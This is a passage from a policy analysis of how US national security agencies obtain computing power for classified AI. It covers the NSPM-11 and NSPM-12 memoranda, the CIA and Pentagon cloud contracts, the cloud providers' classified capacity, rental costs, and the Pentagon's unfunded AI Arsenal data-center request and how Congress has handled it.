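Under NSPM-12, the director of the NSA is the "National Manager" for these systems. The director can issue emergency directives to other agencies in response to a serious security threat or to intelligence that an adversary has the ability and intent to attack. An agency must then take whatever lawful action the director orders to protect the system, even if a company operates it on the agency's behalf. For example, if the NSA learned that foreign hackers could break into a cluster through its management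 software, the director could order an agency to disconnect it, even if the agency objected. The agency's analysts would then lose access to their model until engineers fixed the flaw.

The NSA also sets the requirements, through the committee described below, for "cross-domain solutions", the approved systems that move files between networks at different classification levels. A developer's new model usually has to pass through one to reach a classified network, so slow or strict rules delay updates. NSPM-12 extends this work to separating classification levels on a single machine. If the NSA approved a safe way to do this for AI racks, secret and top-secret users might be able to share a rack, and agencies would need fewer chips. A mistake would expose top-secret material to people without the clearance, so I don't expect approval to come quickly.

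MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes the memorandum as an expansion of the NSA's oversight, which is largely right. The NSA now has a clearer mandate to assess the security of these systems across the government, and it can lend staff to the White House budget office to help oversee civilian agencies. But it already had its emergency power under the 2022 directive, and it lost some authority over routine orders. Trump told the Committee on National Security Systems to decide which of the NSA's standing directives to keep and to reissue those under the committee's name. The NSA must then withdraw the originals.

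The committee writes directives and standards that bind every agency with a national security system. NSPM-11 also assigned it and the budget office to write a policy on the use of AI in those systems. Trump rebuilt the committee with a chair from the National Security Council staff and just four members: the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence community and the federal government, and the NSA's deputy national manager. The NSA also supplies the committee's permanent staff.

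The CIA and the Energy Department, two of the main providers of classified computing, no longer vote on its security rules. Both had votes on the older, much larger committee. The smaller committee should reach decisions faster, but the CIA's director may only recommend an adviser to it. The energy secretary is not on the list of officials who can recommend one, although the committee may add others.

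The CIA kept some independence over its cloud. NSPM-12 requires the committee to ask accredited cloud companies for recommended security settings, except those that support compartmented intelligence, the most closely restricted kind. The committee can issue rules for most classified clouds, but its treatment of the CIA's shared commercial cloud, one of the most important, is "subject to negotiation" with the agency.

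None of these powers lets the NSA or the committee buy chips for another agency. They can raise the cost of a data center by requiring better protection, or lower it by allowing agencies to share the center, but the money has to come from another source.

### How does NSPM-11 differ from NSM-25 on compute?

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists NSM-25 as *National Security Memorandum on AI* and classes it as applying mainly to the government. In the memorandum, Biden told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned, built or renovated computing facilities. Where appropriate, they were to design facilities that could use frontier AI for scientific research and intelligence analysis.

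This left each agency to judge its own needs on its own schedule. Agencies with no construction planned had little to do, and nobody had to calculate the agencies' combined shortfall. Trump's order calls for a joint plan by a fixed date and covers agencies that would never build their own data centers. A promise of access to computing power is more useful to those agencies than advice on designing a building.

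NSM-25 was also broader in other ways than section 4(b) of NSPM-11, which covers only national security users. Biden gave the Energy Department 180 days to start a pilot project on training and running large models across several sites. He told the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits for AI infrastructure, including power lines and clean energy, and he asked the National Science Foundation to share computing power with researchers who lacked it. The Trump administration has dealt with data-center permits in a separate executive order.

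Both presidents made large promises about computing and left the funding to Congress. The White House fact sheet criticizes NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors, but not for its provisions on compute. That criticism would have been hard to make convincingly, because agencies that had followed Biden's instruction in late 2024 would have started designing for dense AI hardware before the shortage became acute, though they could hardly have opened new buildings by the spring of 2026.

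### What does the new memorandum settle?

Four days after Trump signed NSPM-11, Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA data scientist, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, assessed it in essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. They agree that the memorandum makes commanders and agency heads answerable for how their people use AI, but disagree somewhat about how new it is.

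Nguyen writes that the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own, because large cloud companies built the compute and AI developers built the models. He sees NSPM-11 as a way to manage that dependence through contracts, several competing suppliers and the government's own testing. In his view, it settles, on the government's terms, whether a company may switch off a system that an agency relies on, but leaves open who decides what counts as a lawful use.

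His description fits the intelligence agencies' use of Amazon well. It fits the Energy Department and the NSA less well, because the government owns supercomputers such as Venado and the NSA has large data centers of its own, but even there the government depends on companies for chips and models. A contract that stops a supplier from withdrawing a service still doesn't require it to install more racks than the agency has paid for. Nguyen therefore wants Congress to write the main parts of the memorandum into law and to fund compute, talent and independent testing.

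Apart from the political language, Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" from NSM-25. I think he is mostly right about compute, because both presidents wanted agencies to have facilities for frontier AI and neither could fund them by memorandum. The main difference is the joint roadmap, whose value depends on whether it is carried out.

Horowitz's larger worry, also about implementation, is that people will not trust this White House to respect the limits in its own memorandum. He urges Congress to watch closely as it writes the annual defense bill. Lawmakers could apply that advice to compute by asking the budget office for the roadmap, its cost and the name of an official responsible for each new facility.

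## How do agencies rent computing power in classified commercial clouds?

US agencies rent most of their computing power for classified AI from the big cloud companies, chiefly Amazon. An agency places an order under a contract that the CIA or the Pentagon has already negotiated, then pays for the chips or models it uses. The current contracts cover several suppliers and allow billions of dollars of orders, but an agency can rent only what a supplier has installed in an accredited building. Most of the large additions companies have announced since late 2025 are still plans.

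### From one supplier to several

In 2013 the CIA signed a $600 million contract, known as C2S, with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. It gave all the intelligence agencies access to a commercial cloud. By its own account, Amazon opened its first top-secret region in 2014 and its first secret region in 2017, and has since added a second at each level. (A region is a group of data centers that a provider runs together.)

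The CIA added suppliers in November 2020 through the 15-year Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E) contract. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) names Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle as the winners and says they compete for each order. The CIA never published a ceiling on the contract's value. Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal* traces the usual estimate of "tens of billions" of dollars to a 2019 CIA briefing to industry, and reports that the agency would not confirm how many companies had won. The NSA has a separate contract with Amazon, called "Wild and Stormy."

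The Pentagon first tried to hire a single supplier, under a contract called JEDI, but canceled it in 2021 after long legal disputes. In 2022 it awarded the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (Demarest, 2022, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor*). The Pentagon can use JWCC to buy directly from these four companies rather than through resellers.

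A ceiling is the most that agencies may order, and actual orders can be far smaller. In the nearly four years to September 2026, the Pentagon committed about $1 billion through JWCC, according to GovTribe contract data cited in Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). Public contract data may leave out some classified orders.

DISA, which manages JWCC, asked for bids on that contract's successor in September 2026. The new contract, the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Core, is for "hyperscale" providers, the largest cloud companies, and has a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to ten years. If the Pentagon kept ordering at its JWCC pace, it would use about an eighth of that. A companion contract called Premier will cover smaller providers, and MeriTalk reports that young companies could start joining while still seeking security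 authorization.

| Contract | Buyer | Suppliers | Value or ceiling | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2S (2013) | CIA, for the intelligence agencies | Amazon | $600 million | Replaced by C2E |
| C2E (2020) | CIA, for the intelligence agencies | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | Unpublished | In use |
| JWCC (2022) | Pentagon | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | $9 billion | In use |
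| JWCC successor, Core | Pentagon | Not yet known | $21.6 billion | Bids were due October 6 |
| JWCC successor, Premier | Pentagon | Not yet known | Not yet known | Request for bids planned for early 2027 |

DISA's *2025 Forecast To Industry* (2025) expected the main successor contract to be awarded in the third quarter of fiscal year 2027 (April to June 2027). Until then, military commands will keep ordering through JWCC.

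### An order from start to finish

Suppose a military command wants a model to summarize secret supply reports for 500 officers. It first estimates how much the officers will use the model and finds money in its budget. It then takes the request to DISA, which helps it compare the providers' services and prices. DISA also has software that drafts the purchasing documents.

Each specific purchase under the main contract is called a task order. AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* reports that DISA now takes an average of 45 business days to award one. DISA has issued more than 200 task orders under JWCC, mostly for work at Impact Levels 5 and 6. The contract also covers top secret work.

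After the award, the provider opens an account in its secret region for the command. The command can reserve a fixed number of chips or share a pool with other customers. Reserving guarantees that the chips will be available when the officers need them. AWS (2026) has been inviting federal agencies to learn how to reserve capacity in its "AI and HPC Supercomputing Pods", which are part of its new building program for the government.

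The command usually uses a model that the cloud provider hosts, rather than installing one itself. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each offer a catalog of hosted models. The command's software sends a report to the model over the secret network and gets a summary back, so the command never handles the weights. However, the catalog in a secret region may be much shorter than the public one. In October 2026 Amazon added xAI's Grok 4.7 to its catalog in GovCloud, where it also hosts Claude and OpenAI models. GovCloud is for sensitive but unclassified government work, so this did not make Grok available for secret reports.

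Before the officers can use the model on real reports, the hosted service and the command's own system both need security approval. Top-secret intelligence work follows Intelligence Community Directive 503 rather than DISA's standard. Providers often seek approval for many services at once. FedScoop reports that Microsoft's service for OpenAI models was one of 26 products that received top-secret authorization together.

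An intelligence agency follows a similar path through C2E, but fewer details are public. Amazon says CIA Director John Ratcliffe told its June 2026 conference that the agency had cut its buying times from between 12 and 24 months to under six. The CIA has also set up an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for suppliers, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026), but neither change makes more chips available.

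### Who pays for idle chips?

Cloud companies generally charge by the token for a hosted model and by the hour for reserved chips. If each of the 500 officers asks 40 questions a day, and each question takes 10,000 tokens including the reports, the command uses 200 million tokens a day. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, it pays $2,000 a day, or $500,000 over 250 working days.

Reserving a whole Grace Blackwell rack of 72 chips, at an assumed $10 per chip per hour, would cost about $6.3 million a year. The command would need to use the model almost 13 times as much before the rack became cheaper, assuming the rack could handle that much use. Real prices on classified networks are mostly secret and probably higher.

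An agency that reserves chips pays the same whether or not it uses them, so it wastes money when they sit idle at night, when few analysts are working. It can reduce the waste by running less urgent work then, such as translating a backlog of documents.

When the agency pays by the token, the provider bears the cost of idle chips. In an ordinary commercial cloud, the provider can limit its losses by renting those chips to someone else, perhaps in another time zone. It can't do that on a secret network, where the only customers are a few agencies and contractors that tend to work the same hours. A provider therefore has good reason to charge more or keep little spare capacity. That capacity would be most likely to run out in a crisis, when every agency wanted more answers at once.

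This also helps explain why providers did not fill their classified halls with the newest chips before agencies had money to pay for them. A long reservation would give a provider the confidence to build, but it would commit the agency to chips that may be two generations old before the contract ends. Buying the chips would expose the government to the same risk.

### How much is Amazon adding?

On November 24, 2025, Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, and planned to break ground in 2026. MeriTalk noted that the company gave no locations or detailed construction schedule, and Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) said the data centers would "ultimately" provide 1.3 gigawatts.

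That is almost ten times the 135 megawatts in the earlier estimate of what the intelligence agencies' $9 billion request might buy. It could power roughly 9,000 to 11,000 Grace Blackwell racks, depending on how much goes to cooling. But the total covers the unclassified GovCloud as well as the secret and top-secret regions, and Amazon has not said how it will divide the capacity. If only a fifth went to the top-secret regions, they would gain about 260 megawatts.

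The program will include NVIDIA hardware and Amazon's Trainium chips. Trainium could ease the shortage because Amazon can supply it without competing with other buyers for NVIDIA's chips, but it would help only with models that developers have adapted to run on it. Anthropic already runs Claude on Trainium, but officials said in May 2026 that the newest ChatGPT versions required NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell. The mix of chips in the new halls may therefore matter to an agency as much as the total power.

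As of early December 2026, Amazon does not appear to have announced opening any data center in the program. At the end of June, its head of public-sector business, Dave Levy, still called 1.3 gigawatts a "goal". The offer to reserve pods in the fall suggests that some capacity is ready or close, but Amazon was also pitching the offer to universities and private companies, and did not say that any of the capacity was on a classified network. Large data centers usually take a year or two to build, so much of the capacity will probably arrive in 2028 or later. Amazon could install some racks sooner in halls it already has.

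### The contractors' cloud and the $1 billion in credits

Amazon launched its Secret Cloud for Industry on June 30, 2026. Defense contractors can use it for their own classified work, which they previously had to do on machines in their own buildings. DISA has given it a provisional authorization at Impact Level 6, and Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to move work there. According to Konkel, Levy says the service cuts the time to set up a secret computing environment from months to days.

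Contractors build much of the software that agencies run on classified networks, so they need chips on those networks to develop and test it. Amazon is offering contractors up to $20 million in credits to help them move onto these networks. It keeps their work in an environment physically separate from the agencies', so an agency that runs short of chips cannot simply borrow a contractor's idle ones.

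At the same conference, Amazon offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 under the existing C2E contract. Spread evenly over 18 agencies and a little more than four years, that would be about $13 million per agency per year. Agencies earn the credits by moving existing work to Amazon and, according to Channel Dive, must reach migration milestones to receive them.

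Ratcliffe said the CIA would take part. The credits could help an agency that cannot afford to run its old and new systems at the same time during the move. Amazon also presents them as an escape from "rigid vendor lock-in", meaning dependence on the companies that supplied the agency's old machines. But leaving Amazon also becomes expensive once an agency has moved its data and rewritten its software for Amazon's services.

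### What do Microsoft, Google and Oracle have on classified networks?

Microsoft has the clearest public record of running a recent frontier model at both the secret and top-secret levels. DISA authorized Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service for secret work in February 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025). Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability* (2026) reported on January 15 that the model was available in the company's clouds at both levels. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 to the public about five weeks earlier, so the delivery came close to the 30-day target the Pentagon had set on January 9.

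Microsoft has not kept up that speed with later models, at least publicly. *Azure Government* (Sanfilippo, 2024), a guide updated in August 2026, still lists GPT-5.2 as the model in the secret and top-secret clouds. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* announces three GPT-5.6 models for the company's unclassified government cloud.

Hardware may be part of the reason. Microsoft has said that it installed NVIDIA's older H200 chips in its secret and top-secret clouds. That would fit the officials' claim about Grace Blackwell and explain how agencies could be short of the latest OpenAI models even though Microsoft had been offering GPT-5.2 in its top-secret cloud since January. But Microsoft may have newer chips in these clouds that it hasn't announced.

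Google has the necessary approvals to host classified work but may have little hardware for it. A Google executive announced in May 2025 that Google Distributed Cloud, which can run in a data center with no internet connection, had received Impact Level 6 authorization in addition to its existing top-secret accreditation (Palmer, 2025). Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that Google had relatively little equipment inside the accredited area to run classified work at scale (*Google and Pentagon in talks to run TPUs inside classified environments*).

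The two sides were discussing adding more GPU racks and using TPUs, Google's own AI chips, there for the first time. Like Trainium, TPUs would make agencies' supply of computing power less dependent on NVIDIA, and Google mainly runs its Gemini models on them. The report relies on unnamed sources, and it is unclear what Google has installed since.

Oracle also sells isolated cloud regions for classified work and is a vendor on both C2E and JWCC. The U.S. Navy announced in *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders* (2025) that Oracle and Google had won JWCC orders in competition. Oracle has said much less than Microsoft about which frontier models and chips its classified customers can use, so it is hard to tell whether Oracle is a realistic alternative for AI.

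### CoreWeave and Leidos

CoreWeave wants to enter this market with the contractor Leidos. In July 2026, it announced plans to offer services that include training and running models, analyzing imagery and simulating cyberattacks, but it did not specify an agency, building, number of chips or opening date (CoreWeave, 2026).

CoreWeave says that "mission requirements and federal appropriation priorities" will determine what it deploys, which probably means it will not install many chips until an agency has money to rent them. The company has a business reason to be patient, because a few giant customers provide most of its revenue and, as Constantin points out, government work would make it less dependent on them.

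CoreWeave is not a supplier on C2E or JWCC. It could sell through a contract that Leidos holds, or try to join the Pentagon's Premier contract, which will have a tier for infrastructure companies smaller than the hyperscale providers. Premier awards are not due until the third quarter of 2027.

| Provider | Running on classified networks | Planned or under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Two secret and two top-secret regions; Secret Cloud for contractors | Part of a 1.3-gigawatt expansion |
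| Microsoft | GPT-5.2 at secret and top secret | No public date for newer OpenAI models |
| Google | Authorized at both levels, reportedly with little hardware | More GPU racks and the first TPUs |
| Oracle | Isolated cloud regions; frontier models unclear | Little public detail |
| CoreWeave and Leidos | Nothing announced | AI cloud inside SCIFs |

### Have several suppliers reduced the dependence on Amazon?

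The Pentagon seems to have spread its orders across companies more than the intelligence agencies have. Amazon has received $564 million, or 55 percent of the money committed through JWCC. Microsoft has 28 percent, and Google and Oracle share the remaining 17 percent. *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Navy's cloud office gave orders to all four companies. The spending figures cover every kind of cloud service, including storage and ordinary software, so they are only a rough guide to who supplies AI chips.

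The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May 2026 that the intelligence agencies still ran their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud, more than five years after C2E had given them four other suppliers. The report does not give Amazon's exact share, but it is the best evidence available because no public figures show how C2E orders are divided among the companies.

Amazon's lead comes partly from its early start. When the CIA awarded C2E in 2020, Amazon was the only cloud infrastructure company with all the security approvals the work required. The others had to build isolated data centers, get them accredited and hire cleared staff, while the agencies kept adding data and software to Amazon's cloud.

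Moving the data is the easier part of switching providers. An agency could copy a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about nine days. It would then have to recreate the rules on who may see each file, adapt its software to the new provider's services and get a new authority to operate. It might also have to pay for both clouds until the new one worked reliably. Waiting for Amazon to install new chips may look easier to many agencies.

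When agencies use one main provider, their analysts can share data more easily and security officials have fewer systems to check. A bigger pool of customers also leaves fewer chips idle. But during the 2026 shortage, a delay in one company's data centers affected the CIA, the NSA and other agencies at the same time.

If Amazon hosts several developers' models in its classified regions, as it does in GovCloud, an agency can choose among them without changing cloud providers. That would protect the agency against a dispute with one developer, but not against a chip shortage, since all the models would run in the same data centers. The cloud companies are also not neutral between developers, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Google sells its own models.

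The Pentagon is trying to make switching cloud providers easier. The statement of work for the JWCC successor requires suppliers to support data transfer and portability, which could lower the cost of leaving a provider. This will help an agency only if another provider has accredited data halls with suitable chips and room for its work. At the top secret level, Microsoft is the only rival that has publicly shown it can host a recent frontier model, and it has not disclosed how many users its chips there could serve.

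Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), published on December 2, says customers can now also run Claude in their own data centers on hardware that Amazon supplies. The announcement is aimed at regulated industries and does not mention secret networks. If Amazon won approval to do the same for classified work, an agency with a suitable building would no longer have to wait for space in Amazon's data centers, though it would still depend on Amazon for the machines.

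## Is the Pentagon building its own AI data centers, and who is paying?

The Pentagon wants to build its own AI data centers, but as of early December 2026 Congress had not funded them. The Pentagon requested $46 billion for AI infrastructure for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The largest part, $29.5 billion, would go to the AI Arsenal, a plan for highly secure data centers filled with new chips. The administration asked for all of the money through a reconciliation bill, and Congress has not passed one that includes it. There is no public sign that construction has started.

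### What would the $29.5 billion buy?

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), published in April, describes the AI Arsenal in a single paragraph. The Pentagon wants to build "hardened, Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF)-accredited data center facilities across multiple sites" simultaneously, then install an "initial fleet of state-of-the-art GPUs and AI supercomputers" in them. "Hardened" usually means built to withstand an attack, though the document does not define it here. SCIF accreditation would allow the data centers to handle top-secret intelligence.

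The new data centers would replace what the Pentagon calls "scattered clusters" of GPUs, such as Central Command's 28 chips. Small clusters limit what each owner can run, even when the department has enough chips overall. If two commands each own a server with eight H100 chips, neither server can hold the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, but the 16 chips together could.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) sets out the plan for the whole $46 billion. The plan includes a central "training core", regional centers in the United States and abroad, and computers in portable containers for units in the field. The regional centers would sit alongside the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. The training core suggests that the Pentagon wants to train or adapt models itself as well as run commercial ones. The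 plan emphasizes government ownership, but contractors would own and operate some of the capacity.

The Pentagon has not said where the sites are, how many chips it would buy or how much power they would need. The quantity and unit cost columns are empty on the budget form for the AI Arsenal. The same budget book lists the supplier, award date and first delivery date for a $2 million order of nuclear-defense equipment.

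No sites are named for the AI Arsenal, possibly because the Pentagon put it in a procurement account, which is mainly for equipment. Congress normally pays for buildings on bases through the military construction account, where it approves each project with a location and a price. The only defense-wide construction money in the Pentagon's reconciliation request is $407 million for homeland defense projects, including a radar station.

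At the earlier estimate of $8 million per Grace Blackwell rack, including its share of the building, $29.5 billion would pay for roughly 3,700 racks with 265,000 chips. They would draw around 440 megawatts, about a third of the capacity Amazon plans to add for the whole government. If hardening and SCIF construction doubled the cost of the buildings, the Pentagon could afford about 2,500 racks.

### Who would run the data centers and use them?

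Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January AI strategy did not assign anyone to provide computing power. The budget request partly fills that gap. It would give the $29.5 billion to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees the Super Intelligence Office, and the other $16.5 billion to DISA, which answers to the chief information officer. Two parts of the Pentagon would therefore still share the job, with much more money to spend.

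Other agencies could use the computers too. In the overview, the Pentagon calls for "Joint and Interagency AI investment" and says that government-owned infrastructure would increase "federal buying power". A Pentagon official also told DefenseScoop that the data centers would support AI throughout the federal government (*DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*).

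Sharing would suit smaller departments, but the Pentagon has not explained how another agency would get time on the machines, what it would pay, or whose work would come first when the machines were full. In a crisis, a military commander and the State Department would probably both want more computing power.

### Which of the figures overlap?

Press accounts of the plan give several different totals. The budget documents show that most of them overlap:

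| Figure | What it covers | How it relates to the $46 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $29.5 billion | AI Arsenal, under the research and engineering office | Included |
| $4.2 billion | DISA's equipment for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" | Included |
| $12.3 billion | DISA's operating money for the same program | Included |
| $46.0 billion | All three | The total |
| $30.5 billion | AI Arsenal plus a $1 billion investment fund | Overlaps by $29.5 billion |
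| $58.5 billion | AI and military command-and-control systems | Contains the $46 billion |

The first three amounts add up to exactly $46 billion, and the Department of War lists them together under one program. Adding the $29.5 billion or the $4.2 billion to that total would count the same money twice. This is easy to miss because the Pentagon uses "sovereign AI infrastructure" for both the whole program and DISA's smaller equipment line.

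DISA is named in the mandatory overview's tables for the $4.2 billion, although an article about that money in Defence Blog, a military news site, reported that the budget tables did not specify who would manage it. The $58.5 billion figure comes from *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Federal Budget IQ's *DISA’s Expanding Budget* gives a different figure for DISA's operating request, $12.4 billion, probably because of another $85 million that DISA wants for repairing its facilities. DefenseScoop says the AI Arsenal money would pay for the investment fund, but the fund has its own $1 billion in the same budget line.

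The Pentagon's public documents do not mention the intelligence agencies' secret $9 billion chip request, so it is unclear whether that request overlaps with the $46 billion.

The program would be expensive even by Pentagon standards. In the same budget, the Pentagon plans to spend $71.4 billion on nuclear weapons and the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them (Liang, 2026, *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*). The AI request is almost two-thirds of that amount.

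### Why did the plan depend on reconciliation?

The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion in total. Of this, $1.1 trillion was "discretionary" money, which Congress provides in the annual spending bills. The other $350 billion was "mandatory" money, which would come from another law, in this case a reconciliation bill. Despite the name, Congress is not obliged to approve the mandatory money.

To pass such a bill, the House and Senate first adopt a budget plan that sets how much their committees may spend. The committees then write the bill, with the armed services committees responsible for the defense part. As Janes explains, a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority and can avoid a Senate filibuster if it meets certain requirements. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster.

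In the White House's *Rebuilding Our Military Fact Sheet* (2026), the administration says it chose this route because Democrats had demanded more money for other programs whenever defense spending rose. Republicans could pass the bill without Democratic votes, but only if almost all of them agreed.

The choice was especially risky for the AI Arsenal because its discretionary request is zero. Congress could fund the Pentagon's entire request in the annual spending bill without paying for a single AI Arsenal chip. Similarly, the House Appropriations Committee approved DISA's full discretionary request of $6.2 billion, but that request did not include the $16.5 billion for AI infrastructure.

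Federal Budget IQ, a budget analysis service, reviewed the request in mid-2026, when Congress had no reconciliation bill to consider. The service warned that seeking the money through reconciliation "dramatically increases the risk that little if any" of it would be approved, and so far little or none has been.

### What has Congress done?

The first clear resistance came from the president's own party. Novelly (2026) reported on June 10 in *‘A terrible risk’* that senators who write the spending bills had made another reconciliation bill for defense less likely. Lackey wrote in July that top Republican appropriators had turned against the idea, so the administration's emergency war request was the more realistic way to get extra money. That request has no line for AI data centers.

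The $95 billion plan that House Republicans adopted later in July was about a quarter of the size the Pentagon wanted, so it would have left little room for a $46 billion AI program. Senate Republicans still had not agreed on a bill in November. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will expire.

#### The House spending bill

In June, House appropriators added language to their defense spending bill that requires scrutiny of proposed data centers on military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). Hegseth has said he wants to put computing power on bases. The language may be aimed mostly at private projects, such as those the Army invited in November when it offered land at nine bases (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). If the language also applies to the AI Arsenal, the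 reviews could delay construction, but they could also reveal that a base lacks the power or water for the project.

#### The Senate spending bill

In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, published in November, the Senate Appropriations Committee criticized the Pentagon for moving core priorities into one-time mandatory spending. It argued that companies invest in new factories when they expect steady orders, and that a single large payment does not create that expectation.

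The committee also found that one-time money is slower to use. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the government had committed only half of its defense money to contracts and other obligations. If the government committed the AI Arsenal's money at that pace, nearly $15 billion would still be uncommitted a year after Congress approved it.

The committee moved some of the reconciliation request into its own bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill, puts the amount at nearly $69 billion. Four items make up most of it:

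| Item moved into the annual bill | Amount |
|---|---|
| Long-term contracts for munitions | $40.6 billion |
| Golden Dome missile defense | $9.4 billion |
| F-35 fighter aircraft | $5.7 billion |
| Drones | $3.0 billion |
| Everything else | About $10 billion |

The committee therefore cannot have moved the full $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal. It could have included a smaller amount, but it put munitions first, after a war had used up much of the stockpile. It also kept the bill's total almost exactly at the administration's discretionary request, so every addition required a cut elsewhere.

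#### The defense authorization act

The annual defense authorization act, like the intelligence one, does not provide money. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, is the compromise text from House and Senate negotiators. It did not yet have a bill number, so both chambers still had to vote on it.

The AI Arsenal does not appear in any section heading on procurement or research. The closest headings are for a study of the Pentagon's semiconductor needs and a pilot program on data security for AI systems. The spending levels are in separate funding tables, which normally start from the discretionary request. That request is zero for the AI Arsenal, so the negotiators probably did not authorize the full amount. The text also contains the intelligence authorization act, whose spending levels are mostly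 secret.

| Bill | Stage in early December 2026 | Money for the $46 billion program |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | House budget plan adopted; no agreed Senate bill | None provided |
| House defense spending bill | Committee version; not law | Not requested through this bill |
| Senate defense spending bill | Committee version; not law | At most a small part |
| Defense authorization act | Compromise text awaiting votes | No program named; cannot provide money |

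The Pentagon has requested $46 billion, and Congress has appropriated none of it. It is unclear whether the compromise text authorizes a smaller sum. A stopgap spending bill would not help, because such bills generally do not fund new programs, and the AI Arsenal would be one.

Some ordinary data-center work continues without the new money. DISA has been modernizing its facilities under the $931 million agreement it awarded in November 2025, according to the DoD CIO's *In the News*. The announcement does not describe the agreement as an AI project, and its value is about 2 percent of the $46 billion.

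### The case for the plan

The Pentagon mainly argues that buying chips in small batches wastes money. In the mandatory overview, it calls the current approach "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". A single buyer with $29.5 billion should get better prices and earlier delivery than a command ordering 28 chips. It could also buy the same equipment for every site, so engineers would only have to prepare a new model for one kind of machine.

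The Pentagon has not published an estimate of how much it would save, so the amount is hard to tell. Chipmakers have far more commercial orders than they can easily fill, which weakens the bargaining power of even a very large government buyer. Sharing machines is more certain to help, since one command can use chips that another would have left idle.

The second argument is that owning its data centers would give the Pentagon more control. It would not have to wait for a cloud company, as the intelligence agencies had to in 2026. It could also install liquid cooling before needing it and reserve some chips for a crisis.

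Defence Blog adds that commercial clouds may face foreign legal demands or have weaknesses that the Pentagon cannot fully inspect. This is a better argument against ordinary commercial clouds than against classified ones, which the government already supervises closely. Owning a data center also would not give the Pentagon control over the models, because their developers would still have to agree to let it use them.

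The strongest practical reason to build is the shortage of secure space, since companies cannot quickly convert their commercial data halls. The AI Arsenal would add halls designed for both the newest chips and the most closely held intelligence. Very few existing buildings seem to be designed for both.

### Could the Pentagon spend the money well?

Critics can point to both programs' lack of a track record. Defence Blog notes that DISA's $4.2 billion program has "no established baseline, no prior appropriation, and no delivery track record". The AI Arsenal also had no funding in any earlier year. In its budget book, the Pentagon titles the AI Arsenal's entry "Strategy Development" and classifies it as "Not Service Ready".

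The lack of a budget history alone is a weak reason to reject the program, because every new program starts without one. A bigger problem is the lack of a site list, a chip count or a schedule. Without them, Congress cannot judge whether $29.5 billion is too much or too little, or measure progress later.

Building several data centers at once adds to the risk. It would bring capacity to more places sooner, but the sites would compete for transformers, cooling equipment and construction workers with security clearances. The Pentagon would also have less chance to correct mistakes at the first site before repeating them at the others.

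The chips may be old by the time the buildings open. If Congress provided the money in March 2027 and the Pentagon signed contracts six months later, the first halls would open around March 2029, even on the ambitious 18-month schedule that the America First Policy Institute suggested. That is almost three years after the budget request, and NVIDIA would probably have released two or three newer generations of chips by then.

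The Pentagon could avoid most of this by ordering the chips last, but it would then have to design the halls for machines that did not exist yet. If power and cooling needs jumped again, as they did with Grace Blackwell, it might have to rebuild a new hall before using it, unless it had paid for spare capacity from the start. Older chips would still be useful, though perhaps not for the newest models.

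Replacing the chips is also a long-term cost. At the $4 million per rack assumed earlier, 3,700 racks would cost about $15 billion, so replacing them every five years would cost around $3 billion a year. Electricity might add another $300 million a year. The Department of War plans $1.2 billion of discretionary money for this budget line from 2028 to 2031, and the line also pays for many unrelated programs. The plan excludes any future reconciliation money, which the Pentagon cannot count on getting.

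The Senate committee's complaint about one-time spending applies only partly to the AI Arsenal, because a single large payment suits a building reasonably well, since most of its cost comes once. But the chips, power and staff need funding every year.

Officials have said little publicly about these problems. When DefenseScoop asked about the timeline and overall vision, the Pentagon official stressed the infrastructure's importance and referred to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, but did not give an opening date in the published remarks.

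## What do the Energy Department's laboratories and federal land add?

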